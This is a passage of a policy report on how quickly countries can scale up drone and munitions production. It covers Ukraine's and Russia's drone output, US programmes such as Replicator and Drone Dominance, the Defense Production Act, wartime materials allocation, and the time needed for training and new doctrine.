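| 2025 | 3 million (FPVs only) | at least 4 million |
| 2026 | 5 to 6 million | 10 million |

Both figures for 2022 and the lower one for 2023 come from a study by the Kyiv School of Economics and Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster. Kabachynskyi described the study in UNITED24 Media. The higher figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026), and the lower one for 2024 from Interfax-Ukraine. The 3 million for 2025 is the number of FPVs the army expected to receive, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025).

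The latest figure, for 2026, is the least certain. Костенко's *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість* (2026) reported President Zelensky's June forecast of about 10 million drones by the end of the year. TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* (2026) puts output on track for only 5 or 6 million. In late November, RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* quoted an estimate of 8 to 9 million FPVs, which fits the defence ministry's deliveries better than TechRadar's figure does. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reported in October that the ministry had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The ministry's procurement agency supplied about 2.4 million FPVs in 2025, so the same rise over a full year would give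 roughly 9 million, though the ministry's ratio covers drones of every type.

Many reports also present production capacity as output. The study that Kabachynskyi described projected capacity of up to 4 million drones in 2024, about twice what Ukraine made. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts FPV drone capacity at more than 8 million a year, while the army expected 3 million in 2025.

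### Workshops, parts and orders

An FPV drone has a light frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a small circuit board that controls its flight. Hobbyists were racing similar drones before the war, so factories, mainly in China, already made the parts in large numbers. A workshop could buy the parts, solder them together and attach an explosive charge. Denain and Rivière note that production began in "artisan workshops", with no traditional factories, and grew to more than 2 million drones a year.

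Hundreds of companies began making drones. Ukraine registered 41 new aircraft makers in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, and almost all of the growth came from drones, according to OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre. If one company failed, the others could keep producing, whereas the US Army was left short of shells because one company had trouble with a single plant in Texas.

The government made it easy for small companies to sell drones. It allowed makers a profit of up to 25 per cent and paid part of the price in advance, which helped workshops too small to borrow. In 2025 the procurement agency bought most of its FPVs through direct contracts with Ukrainian manufacturers. It bought another 200,000 drones through DOT-Chain Defence, an online system in which units choose the models and the agency pays the maker. Units also earn points for hits they can prove on video and can exchange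 them for more drones, so money moves quickly towards whatever works at the front.

Ukraine's arms makers are now limited more by orders than by factories. In 2022 they produced $1 billion worth of weapons of all kinds, which was all they could make. In 2025 they produced $12 billion worth but could have produced $35 billion, according to NV's *За год в Украине кодифицировали более 500 новых образцов БПЛА*. Manufacturers probably overstate their potential, and parts might run out before they reached it. Even so, the American shell programme had the opposite problem, because it had the money but not the working plants.

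The same approach has carried over to other weapons. In 2025, Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones, which hunt other drones. Its output of ground robots rose from two in 2022 to 200 in 2023 and 3,000 in 2024, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

### Russia's plant at Alabuga

Russia, by contrast, scaled up a larger drone by buying an Iranian design, the Shahed-136, and building a plant for it in the Alabuga economic zone in Tatarstan. The Shahed-136 is propeller-driven, flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target. The contract called for 6,000 drones by September 2025. Workers would first assemble 600 from Iranian parts and then switch to bodies made in Russia, according to Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia’s Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023). Starting with kits let the plant train its workers and deliver weapons before its own production lines were ready.

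| Period | Drones per month |
|---|---|
| July to October 2023 | at least 105 |
| January to September 2024 | 640 |
| 2025 | 2,500 |
| March 2026 | 5,500 |
| August 2026 | 5,800 |

The 2023 figure is an estimate from serial numbers on wreckage. The 2024 figure covers only the Alabuga plant and comes from Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia increases Shahed attack drone production for winter campaign against Ukraine* (2024). The later figures cover all of Russia, including a second plant at Izhevsk. The 2025 rate comes from UNITED24 Media (2025), citing the New York Times. The 2026 rates come from Ukrainian military intelligence, as reported in UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026), and no independent source has confirmed them. But the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) reports more than 35,000 Shahed-type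 drones hit in under ten months, with each hit recorded on video. That is about 3,600 a month, and Russia could hardly sustain those losses without making thousands of drones a month.

From mid-2024 to March 2026, Russia's drone output doubled about every seven months, close to the eight-month doubling time of American fighter production in the Second World War. It then almost stopped growing, partly because Russia moved some capacity to faster, jet-powered drones. The small turbojet engines for these come mostly from China, and one Ukrainian report in October put jet-drone output at 2,000 a month instead of 3,000, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*. Materials could also limit production. Leaked documents in *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describe a carbon-fibre plant that could raise output by 78 per cent, but not until 2029.

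### Why the world figure looks so modest

Denain and Rivière's table of demand shocks showed world FPV output growing only 1.32-fold a year after the invasion, while Ukraine's drone output grew at least 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025. World output probably grew more slowly because the world was already making millions of drones for other buyers.

For example, they estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025 and that output doubles every 33 months, which implies about 12.4 million in 2024. Ukraine's output rose from 2.2 million to 4 million over the same year, accounting for half of the world's increase. Output in all other countries combined grew only 1.18-fold, from 10.2 million to 12 million, which lowers the average growth rate.

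Part of Ukraine's growth came from a change in where the work was done. An FPV assembled in Kyiv from imported motors counts as Ukrainian output, although the motor factory may have been running for years. A country that can buy parts on the world market can expect growth like Ukraine's, at least while its share of that market is small. If it has to make the parts itself, the slower world growth rate may be a better guide.

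### Jamming and redesign

An FPV drone receives its pilot's commands and sends back video by radio. A jammer near the target transmits noise on the same frequencies. As the drone approaches, the noise gets stronger and the pilot's signal gets weaker, so the pilot often loses control in the last few hundred metres. The maker can switch to frequencies the jammer doesn't cover, until the enemy builds one that does. Both sides also fly drones that trail an optical fibre, which jammers can't affect, although the spool adds weight and the fibre can snag. Better software also helps. The Archer AI, made by the US company Neros, can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026).

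Soldiers and manufacturers usually say that a design stays effective for a few weeks to a few months, but systematic measurements are scarce. The rate of replacement fits that range, with Ukraine's defence ministry approving more than 500 new drone models in 2025, about ten a week. Written testimony published by the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) says American suppliers should improve their drones "in weekly or monthly cycles, not years". Larger drones stay effective longer, but still not for very long. Russia attacked Kyiv with a group of Geran-3 jet drones in June 2025. Ukraine's interceptors could catch them, and by the end of that year Russia was testing the faster Geran-4, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*.

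This is a problem for a country that stockpiles one superior design. Only part of the stock will be useful:

useful stock = drones launched per month × months the design stays effective

Suppose a country builds 10,000 drones a month for two years and stores all 240,000. Suppose also that the enemy finds a counter three months after first facing them. If the country launches 20,000 a month, it will have used 60,000 by then, and the other 180,000 will have lost much of their value. To use all 240,000 in time, it would have to launch 80,000 a month and have enough trained operators to fly them.

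The three months begin when the enemy learns how the drone works, so a secret stockpile could stay effective for years and then be used in one very heavy attack. But a drone is hard to keep secret once thousands of people have built and tested it. A safer plan is to store frames, motors and batteries, which age slowly, and to add radios and software just before use. A government could also pay for spare assembly capacity instead of finished drones.

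Countermeasures also shorten the window of superiority. The formula for that window assumed that the rival has to field the same weapon, but a rival facing a better drone may only need a better jammer. An AI lead would then help a country most if it can keep redesigning its drones faster than the enemy adapts. AI is well suited to this work because much of it is software and the results of each attack arrive within hours.

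### The American record

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, which aimed to field "multiple thousands" of cheap uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds, according to current and former officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is secret. Officials told MeriTalk that the programme had put thousands more on contract, and its supporters say it changed how the department buys new technology. But it missed its target by a wide margin, while Ukraine's yearly drone output rose by millions over the same two years.

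The next attempt, Drone Dominance, began in December 2025 with $1 billion and borrows from Ukraine's methods. Military operators fly competing drones, and the best-scoring companies get the largest orders. The original plan was to buy 30,000 drones between February and July 2026 and about 340,000 over two years, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The current aim is more than 200,000 by January 2028.

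Companies that won Pentagon drone orders in March 2026 had 4.5 months to deliver. By 25 August, more than five months later, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered, and only three of the eleven companies had finished, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). In 2025, Ukraine made 13,440 drones about every 30 hours. The article attributes the delays to a shortage of motors, batteries, sensors and chips from suppliers the Pentagon may legally use, since the law bars Chinese ones. The American companies can assemble drones quickly, but the scarcest part limits their output, as it does with shells.

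US companies can design drones quickly. Swarm Defense built a prototype in two and a half weeks for a November test of reusable bomber drones (Shephard, *Pentagon's bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*, 2026). Larger orders may draw in more suppliers, and the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones after a second competition in August (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). But American demand is still small compared with Ukraine's. Ukraine set aside more than 110 billion hryvnias (about $2.5 billion) for drones in 2025 alone (Delo.ua, *Производство дронов в Украине в 2025 году выросло втрое*, 2026).

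### Which weapons can follow

Ukraine's speed carries over to weapons that a workshop can assemble from mass-market parts, such as small attack drones, interceptor drones, light bombers and simple ground robots. It doesn't carry over to ballistic-missile interceptors, large rocket motors, shells or crewed aircraft, because they need parts or materials that few civilian products use. Even an FPV drone needs explosives, so a shortage of them can delay drone production too.

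The weapons that scale up fastest also have shorter ranges and do less damage. The table compares them with the Tomahawk cruise missile. Soha's *3.000 chiếc UAV Geran-4/5 đang được sản xuất mỗi tháng* (2026) reported the Geran figures, which come from Ukrainian military intelligence.

| Weapon | Range (km) | Warhead (kg) | Time to scale up or deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | about 15 | 1 to 3 | thousands to hundreds of thousands a year within about a year |
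| Geran-4 | 850 | at least 50 | 8 to 10 months from test launches to mass production, in an existing plant |
| Tomahawk | about 1,600 | about 450 | 34 months from a new contract to the first missiles |

An FPV can do some of artillery's work near the front, but it can't reach a bridge 300 kilometres away. A Geran-4 can, but its warhead is about a ninth the size of a Tomahawk's. Drones also miss often. Ukrainian drones hit almost 820,000 targets in 2025, according to UNN's *Last year, the Defense Forces eliminated 240,000 occupiers* (2026), or roughly one for every four or five drones made that year.

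The Geran falls between the two extremes. Its airframe is simple enough for a new plant to copy, but Russia needed more than three years to reach its current production rate, and the jet versions depend on an engine that Russia mostly imports. A country that wanted long-range drones within a few months would need to have the plant and the engine supplier already.

A leader in AI could field better small drones within months, but so could its rival, because both can buy the same kinds of parts and study each other's wreckage. Ukraine started early, but Russia now builds FPV drones by the million too.

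## What can emergency legal powers speed up?

A workshop can build small drones from parts already on sale, but shells, rocket motors and interceptors need specialised plants, and the companies that could build those plants often have other customers waiting. A government can speed up production by using emergency powers to order companies to make weapons before anything else, allocate scarce materials, pay for factories and suspend rules that delay construction. The United States did most of this during the Second World War, and the powers that American presidents use today grew out of that experience.

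### How Washington took over industry

Congress passed the First War Powers Act eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It let the president reorganise federal agencies and sign contracts without the usual competition. The Second War Powers Act, in March 1942, let him allocate any scarce material or facility and made it a crime to disobey an allocation order.

President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 and put Donald Nelson, a Sears executive, in charge. The board could tell companies what to make and what to stop making. It ended civilian car production, and the last cars left the assembly lines in February. American factories had made more than three million cars in 1941, but in 1943 they made 139. Ending car production took only weeks, but refitting the plants for tanks and aircraft engines took many months.

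Companies also worried about owning factories that nobody would need after the war. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency set up in 1940, removed that risk by paying for the factories and owning them. Companies ran the factories, often for a nominal rent, and could buy them later. The corporation committed roughly $9 billion to some 2,300 projects, including Willow Run. By the end of the war it owned nearly all of the country's synthetic rubber capacity and most of its aircraft capacity. It also ordered machine tools before any weapons company had asked for them, so toolmakers could expand early. American machine-tool output rose from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942.

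### Why priority ratings failed

At first, officials directed materials mainly through *priority ratings*, codes on orders that showed suppliers which customers to serve first. The armed services gave out the top rating so freely that it became much less useful for ranking orders. Officials then created higher ratings, and the services overused those too.

Suppose a mill can roll 100,000 tonnes of steel a month, and customers with the top rating have ordered 130,000. The mill can't use the rating to decide which of them should go without. One shipyard may get all its steel but no copper, while another has copper but is waiting for steel, so neither can finish a ship.

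In mid-1942 the board tried having each large factory report its needs for the next quarter and then giving it an allotment. Thousands of factories sent in forms, but the board's staff had no good way to tell which requests matched the weapons the services most wanted.

The *Controlled Materials Plan*, which the board announced in November 1942, started from the weapons programmes instead. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium, because almost every weapon needed at least one of them. Each claimant, such as the Army, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, told the board how much of each metal its programme would need, and the board cut the requests to fit the expected supply. The claimants divided their shares among their main contractors, who passed part of each share down to their own suppliers. A contractor could only order metal already allotted to it.

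The plan took full effect in July 1943, and the worst confusion eased. The plan was probably not the only cause, because factories had already made much of their wartime gain, new metal plants were opening, and the services had lowered their demands. Economists at the board, including Simon Kuznets, had warned in 1942 that the military programme for 1943 was larger than the economy could deliver. After a bitter argument, the military chiefs cut it that November from about $93 billion to about $80 billion.

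AI could probably do the calculations for a materials allocation plan in hours and update them whenever a mill broke down. This would help most with misallocated materials, such as copper sent to the wrong shipyard. But the calculations would need honest reports from companies, which have a reason to overstate their needs and hoard the extra. Officials would also have to give some users, such as the Navy, less steel than they wanted.

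### The Defense Production Act

When the Korean War began, Congress revived several wartime powers through the Defense Production Act of 1950. It soon let several parts of the act expire, according to The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts that remain.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other work. The Pentagon uses this power for hundreds of thousands of orders a year. The president can also allocate materials, but to control a material's distribution across the civilian market he must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence. Title III authorises loans, loan guarantees, subsidies, purchases and commitments to buy products that a company hasn't made yet.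 Title VII, among other powers, lets competing companies make voluntary agreements for national defence, with protection from antitrust law, which normally stops rivals from coordinating their production.

The Truman administration used the Act on a large scale. US military spending rose from about $14 billion in fiscal year 1950 to about $50 billion in 1953. Loans and purchase commitments helped double the country's aluminium capacity, quadruple its tungsten mining and start a titanium industry. Officials also brought back the Controlled Materials Plan in 1951. The president's powers had limits. In April 1952 Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The steelworkers then struck for more than seven weeks.

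### What the Act has done since 2020

Title I's clearest recent success came during the pandemic. In April 2020 the government used the Act to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors for $489 million, and the company delivered the last one about five months later. General Motors had started the project before the order, so the law may not have sped it up much. This was also an easy case by this report's standards, because the company adapted an existing electronics plant in Indiana to make a ventilator that a small firm, Ventec, had already designed.

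Priority orders for vaccines took factory capacity from other drugs. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon warned of a shortage of its treatment for thyroid eye disease, because the factory that filled its vials had to make room for vaccines. Title I had moved vaccines ahead of other products without adding any filling lines.

Title III of the Defense Production Act can add capacity, but its results take longer to appear. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, including $10 billion in a single pandemic law and $600 million in a law passed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 the Pentagon used the Act to guarantee a minimum price for ten years to MP Materials, which mines the rare earth metals used in strong magnets. The company expects its new magnet plant to open in 2028, about three years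 after the deal.

The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal year 2027, more than twice the total since 2020. It wants $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Officials evidently think much of the delay comes from defense contractors' suppliers, as the American shortage of TNT suggests.

Presidents have also used the Act for purposes far from weapons. In October 2026 the Trump administration put some of the Act's funds into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). One of a series of energy declarations the president had issued in April called petroleum production and refining essential to defence and waived several of the Act's usual conditions for financing them, according to Akin's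 *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). Experts doubted that the money would raise refining output as the administration claimed, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that governments of both parties have turned a wartime tool into a way to subsidise favoured industries. Money spent on a pipeline is not available for rocket motors.

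In June 2026 President Trump invoked the voluntary-agreements power for munitions. His memo cited fragile supply chains, limited capacity and parts that take a long time to make (Edwards 2026, *Michael Cadenazzi*). Munitions makers can now discuss shared shortages in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial policy, said he had been working on the idea since about September 2025 (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). Permission for these talks therefore took about nine months, and the companies have yet to show that the talks produce more missiles.

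### Ten weeks at a time

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress renewed it for five years in 2014 and for six in 2018, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Since 2025 the extensions have been much shorter.

| Date | What happened | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act lapsed for about six weeks | none |
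| November 2025 | Congress revived it in a law that also ended a government shutdown | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | Congress extended it in the annual defence bill | 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | The president signed another extension in a temporary funding law | 11 December 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) and its 2026 update give the dates of the two extensions in 2025. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies couldn't issue new priority-rated contracts during the lapse, but they could arguably place rated orders under existing ones. The law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts explained that the government also couldn't make new awards under the Act, but companies mostly kept working on those it had already funded. A few sections of the Act,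 including the one on voluntary agreements, never expire, so the June 2026 munitions plan doesn't depend on the next renewal.

The temporary funding law that extended the Act in September also bars the Pentagon, with a few exceptions, from using the law's money to produce new items or to raise production rates above those of fiscal year 2026, according to the text on GovInfo. The president could therefore order a company to put missiles first while the Pentagon had no money from that law to buy them faster. By mid-November the risk of a year-long stopgap had risen, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The Pentagon had also put $113 billion for industrial capacity into a separate request that needed a party-line vote, and the Democrats were due to take control of both chambers soon.

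The proposed DPA Modernization Act would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The House bill would make it easier to spend money quickly, for example by letting some projects above $50 million go ahead without an act of Congress. It would also narrow Title I, which the president could use only after declaring a national emergency or a natural disaster, or during a public health emergency.

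### The Act and AI companies

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models, according to a public statement by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic had refused to drop the limits, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Instead of invoking the Act, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. When the Congressional Research Service summarised recent uses of the Act in August, it listed none against an AI company.

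It is unclear whether such an order would have been legal. The regulations for rated orders let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that a model without those limits was a different product, and the government could have replied that it wanted the same product on different terms. Joe Biden had used the Act less forcefully in 2023, relying on its power to gather information when he ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

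An emergency order against an AI company could shorten a contract dispute, but the company's model would still need security approval before it ran on classified networks.

### China and Europe

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since 2010, gives the state broader powers than the American Act does. Once the legislature's standing committee approves a mobilisation and the president orders it, officials can requisition civilian property and direct companies to make military goods. Even in peacetime, the law requires selected companies to prepare to switch to military production and some large construction projects to meet military requirements. China hasn't fought a major war under this law, so nobody knows how well officials would use it.

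European governments have similar powers under national laws, but they have been cautious about giving them to the European Union. The Commission asked for the power to put some orders ahead of others when it proposed ASAP, its ammunition programme, but member governments removed it. The European Defence Industry Programme, adopted in December 2025 with €1.5 billion, allows priority orders if governments agree that there is a supply crisis. In June 2025 the Commission proposed that authorities decide on permits for defence projects within 60 days.

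Stronger emergency powers don't necessarily speed up construction. Chinese companies already build greenfield factories at least twice as fast as American companies do, without any mobilisation order, even though an American president can give a factory's orders priority. Experienced builders and nearby suppliers probably explain more of this gap than emergency law does.

### Which steps a law can shorten

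Emergency legal powers work best on delays caused by decisions, such as permits, contracts or places in a queue, but do little about those caused by physical processes or a shortage of skill.

| Step | What a law can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Set deadlines, limit lawsuits, skip reviews | Make an explosives plant safe next to a town |
| Order of delivery | Put weapons first in the queue | Lengthen the supply for everyone |
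| Finance | Lend, buy in advance, own the plant | Provide money that Congress hasn't voted |
| Work with rivals | Protect companies from antitrust cases | Make them share their best methods |
| Curing and cooling | Pay for more ovens | Make propellant harden sooner |
| Qualification | Let officials accept more risk | Show that a new plant's parts are good |
| Training | Pay trainees, keep skilled workers out of the army | Give a new welder ten years' experience |
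| Machine tools | Move one buyer ahead of another, order early | Create machines that nobody has built |

*Qualification* means showing a customer that parts from a new plant or process are good enough to use. It can take many months, because inspectors have to measure and test parts, and may have to fire a finished weapon. In November 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out how the cost and length of qualification hold back 3D printing for defence, according to Newsroom America. If the government is still collecting these figures, forecasters should be careful about assuming that AI will halve the cost and time.

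Permitting may get faster. Senators agreed on a bipartisan bill in September 2026 that would give agencies two years to complete a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Opponents would have 150 days to sue. The bill isn't law, and its two-year limit is longer than Tesla took to build its Shanghai plant and start trial production.

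Some laws create delays that the government could remove by itself. American drone makers fell behind partly because the law bars them from using Chinese motors and batteries in military drones. Congress could lift that ban in a day, but the drones would then depend on parts from a country that the United States may have to fight.

A similar ban on Chinese rare-earth magnets takes full effect on 1 January 2027. Congress passed the first restrictions for 2019, but industry groups say companies still can't comply, according to RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), which blames the companies for lobbying against the deadline instead of investing. They may have been stalling, since they had won delays before, but unlike the price guarantee for MP Materials, a ban alone doesn't pay anyone to open a magnet factory.

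### One plant, five legal regimes

A hypothetical missile-parts plant shows how these measures combine. Without special measures, the company needs 8 months to arrange financing and 10 months to get permits, and it starts both at the same time. Construction starts once it has both and takes 12 months. The company orders machine tools as soon as the financing is ready, and they arrive 18 months later. Once the building is finished and the tools have arrived, installing and qualifying everything takes 9 months.

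Three emergency measures are available. Waiving most rules cuts permitting to 2 months, government financing takes 1 month, and a priority rating shortens tool delivery from 18 months to 10.

| Measures | Building ready (month) | Tools arrive (month) | Plant qualified (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 26 | 35 |
| Rules waived | 20 | 26 | 35 |
| Fast finance | 22 | 19 | 31 |
| Rules waived and fast finance | 14 | 19 | 28 |
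| All three | 14 | 11 | 23 |

The three measures together save a year, which is as long as the capability lead in the earlier examples. The remaining 23 months are almost entirely construction and qualification, which laws can do little to speed up. AI would have to help there by organising the work better.

Saving the year is also harder for a whole country than for one plant. If toolmakers are already working at full capacity, every machine that reaches this plant eight months early delays a machine for another plant. A government that rated every weapons plant top priority would repeat the mistake of 1942. To get more tools, a government has to order them before the plants exist, as the Defense Plant Corporation did, and accept that some may never be used.

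### Special zones with waived rules

Some proposals go further and suggest areas where most planning, environmental and labour rules don't apply. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, governments set up special economic zones for robot-built factories. Supporters argue that AI could plan a factory in days, so months of permits would become the slowest step. This argument is reasonable if robots and AI-directed workers can build quickly, but it is much weaker for weapons plants today. In the example, waiving the rules alone saves nothing, because the tools arrive last. Waiving them saves 3 months once fast finance is in place, and 8 months once the tools also have priority.

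Existing special economic zones usually offer more than legal exemptions. The one that houses Russia's Alabuga drone plant could provide land, buildings and tax breaks as well as friendly officials, but Russia's drone production still took years to scale up. In 2025 Denmark's government moved to set aside more than 20 laws and regulations for a plant where the Ukrainian company Fire Point would make rocket fuel. Exempting a single urgent project is easier to defend than exempting a whole region, because the public can see which rules the government is dropping and why.

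Zones would help retrofits least, because a converted factory already has its land, power connection and many of its permits. For energetics plants, waiving the wrong rules could lose far more time than it saved. In October 2025 an explosion at a Tennessee company that made explosives for the military killed 16 people and destroyed the building where they worked. A zone could safely drop duplicate reviews and long waits for signatures, but it should keep the safety limits on storing explosives and spacing buildings.

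## How long do training, doctrine and reorganisation take?

A government that opens a missile plant a year early still needs crews, mechanics and commanders who know how to use the missiles. The timeline for the invented missile allowed four months to train them. That is plausible when a new weapon does an old job better, because the unit receiving it can keep its organisation. A weapon that requires a new way of fighting usually takes years longer, and sometimes decades.

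### Training people and training units

| Who | Training before joining a combat unit |
|---|---|
| US Air Force fighter pilot | about two years |
| US Army infantry soldier | 22 weeks, up from 14 before 2018 |
| Ukrainian infantry soldier | about a month until late 2024, then six to seven weeks |
| Ukrainian FPV drone pilot | a few weeks to two months |

The figure for drone pilots is the roughest because many separate schools and units run the courses. All of these people still have a lot to learn when they arrive. A new fighter pilot, for example, needs several more months in the squadron before flying combat missions, and usually some years before leading other pilots.

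Units take longer to train than individuals. Under a cycle the US Army introduced around 2021, a unit spends eight months taking in new equipment and eight months training, and is then available for missions for eight more. A brigade that received a new weapon at the start of the cycle would be ready 16 months later. The Army chose those periods for peacetime and could shorten them in a war, but even half the time, eight months, would be twice the time allowed in the missile example.

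Expanding a force quickly is harder still, because the best instructors are already in combat units. Suppose an air force has 1,000 pilots and a two-year training course. It moves 200 pilots out of their squadrons to teach, and each of them produces three graduates a year. The squadrons have only 800 pilots for the first two years. They then gain 50 a month, so they are back to 1,000 about 28 months after the start. In the Second World War the US Navy sent experienced pilots home to teach, while Japan mostly kept its best pilots in combat until they were killed.

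AI could shorten some training. Ukrainian drone pilots already practise on laptop simulators, and an AI tutor could assess every simulated flight and pick the next exercise. It would help less with fighter pilots, whose training also depends on aircraft, weather and flying hours.

### The brigades of 2023

Before its summer 2023 offensive, Ukraine tried to train whole units within weeks. Its allies trained and equipped about nine new brigades, and many of the soldiers had never fought. That January, a battalion began about five weeks of training at an American base in Germany, where it learned to use Bradley fighting vehicles together with infantry and artillery.

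The offensive began in early June. Near the town of Orikhiv, columns of Bradleys and German Leopard tanks ran into deep minefields, where Russian helicopters and artillery hit the stranded vehicles. American and European officials later estimated that Ukraine lost up to 20 percent of the equipment it committed in the first two weeks. Ukraine then stopped most large armoured attacks and sent small groups of infantry forward on foot, and the loss rate fell to about 10 percent. After five months Ukraine had advanced about 17 kilometres.

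Short training was probably only one cause. Ukraine had few aircraft to protect its columns and too little mine-clearing equipment, and Russia had spent months digging in. Valerii Zaluzhny, who commanded Ukraine's forces, replaced some officers and moved soldiers between brigades, but the advance didn't speed up. He came to blame mines, and drones that let each side see almost everything the other did. Still, losses fell because Ukraine used the same vehicles more cautiously, which suggests that the first attacks required coordination that new units hadn't had time to learn.

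### Does the equipment matter less than its use?

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued for decades that how armies use their weapons explains more about who wins than the weapons do. His 2004 book *Military Power* describes what he calls the modern system, the methods armies had worked out by 1918 to survive heavy firepower. Soldiers spread out, use cover, and move in small groups while other weapons suppress enemy fire. Defenders hold several lines and keep reserves behind them. Armies that master these methods lose far fewer people to new weapons than armies that don't.

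Biddle's best-known evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army with very few losses. He studied simulations of one tank battle and found that American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis kept their old equipment but prepared their positions properly and posted sentries. Biddle argues that the coalition's better sights and armour, the usual explanation for the one-sided result, were so effective because the Iraqis made mistakes that a skilled army would have avoided.

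He applied the same argument to Ukraine in a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, which the Saltzman Institute at Columbia University summarises. He argued that both sides have adapted in ways that greatly reduce the effect of new equipment, so a war fought with modern tools has produced results closer to those of the world wars. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* repeats his list of six inventions that people wrongly expected to transform war by themselves, including dynamite, the torpedo and the aeroplane.

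A Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper disagrees, arguing that the changes in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural shift in how wars are fought. The drone war has grown since Biddle wrote in 2023, when Ukraine made at most 800,000 drones a year, but his argument can hold even if drones are important. It implies that a country with better drones gains most before its enemy learns to disperse, hide and jam, and that an army that already does those things may lose little.

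This complicates forecasts that turn an AI lead directly into military strength. If skill in using weapons matters more than the weapons, the leader has to improve its units as well as its weapons. AI could help with that too, and an AI that could quickly teach a mediocre army the modern system might be more useful than a better missile.

### Aircraft carriers, from 1918 to 1944

Michael Horowitz, another American political scientist, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that how soon a force takes up an innovation depends on its *adoption capacity*. The force needs enough money, and it needs enough flexibility to reorganise around the innovation. Money is a smaller obstacle when civilian companies already make the technology. Reorganising is harder when the innovation changes what the force thinks its main job is, or threatens the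 status of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

Albert Chavez's review of Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* gives his main cases. The costs in this table are rough summaries.

| Innovation | Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | very high | low | a few states build them, and many rely on an ally's |
| Carrier warfare | very high | high | few navies master it |
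| Suicide bombing | low | high for established groups | al-Qaeda adopts it, but the Provisional IRA doesn't |

The aircraft carrier is the best example of how long reorganisation can take. These dates come mainly from Wildenberg (2004), in *Midway*, but the last three come from Marcus Jones's article in Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1918 | Britain's *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, enters service |
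| 1922 | The American and Japanese navies commission their first carriers |
| 1925 | The American carrier *Langley* has never had more than six planes in the air at once |
| January 1929 | The larger *Saratoga* launches 83 planes in a mock raid on the Panama Canal |
| Mid-1930s | American officers understand that a carrier must find and hit enemy carriers first |
| 1941 | The US Navy writes that doctrine down, and Japan groups its carriers into one air fleet |
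| June 1942 | American carriers win the Battle of Midway |
| Spring 1943 | The US Navy still has no settled guidance on organising several carriers together |
| Mid-1943 | New Pacific Fleet doctrine lets carriers move between groups without retraining |
| Early 1944 | Task Force 58 fights with several coordinated groups of carriers |

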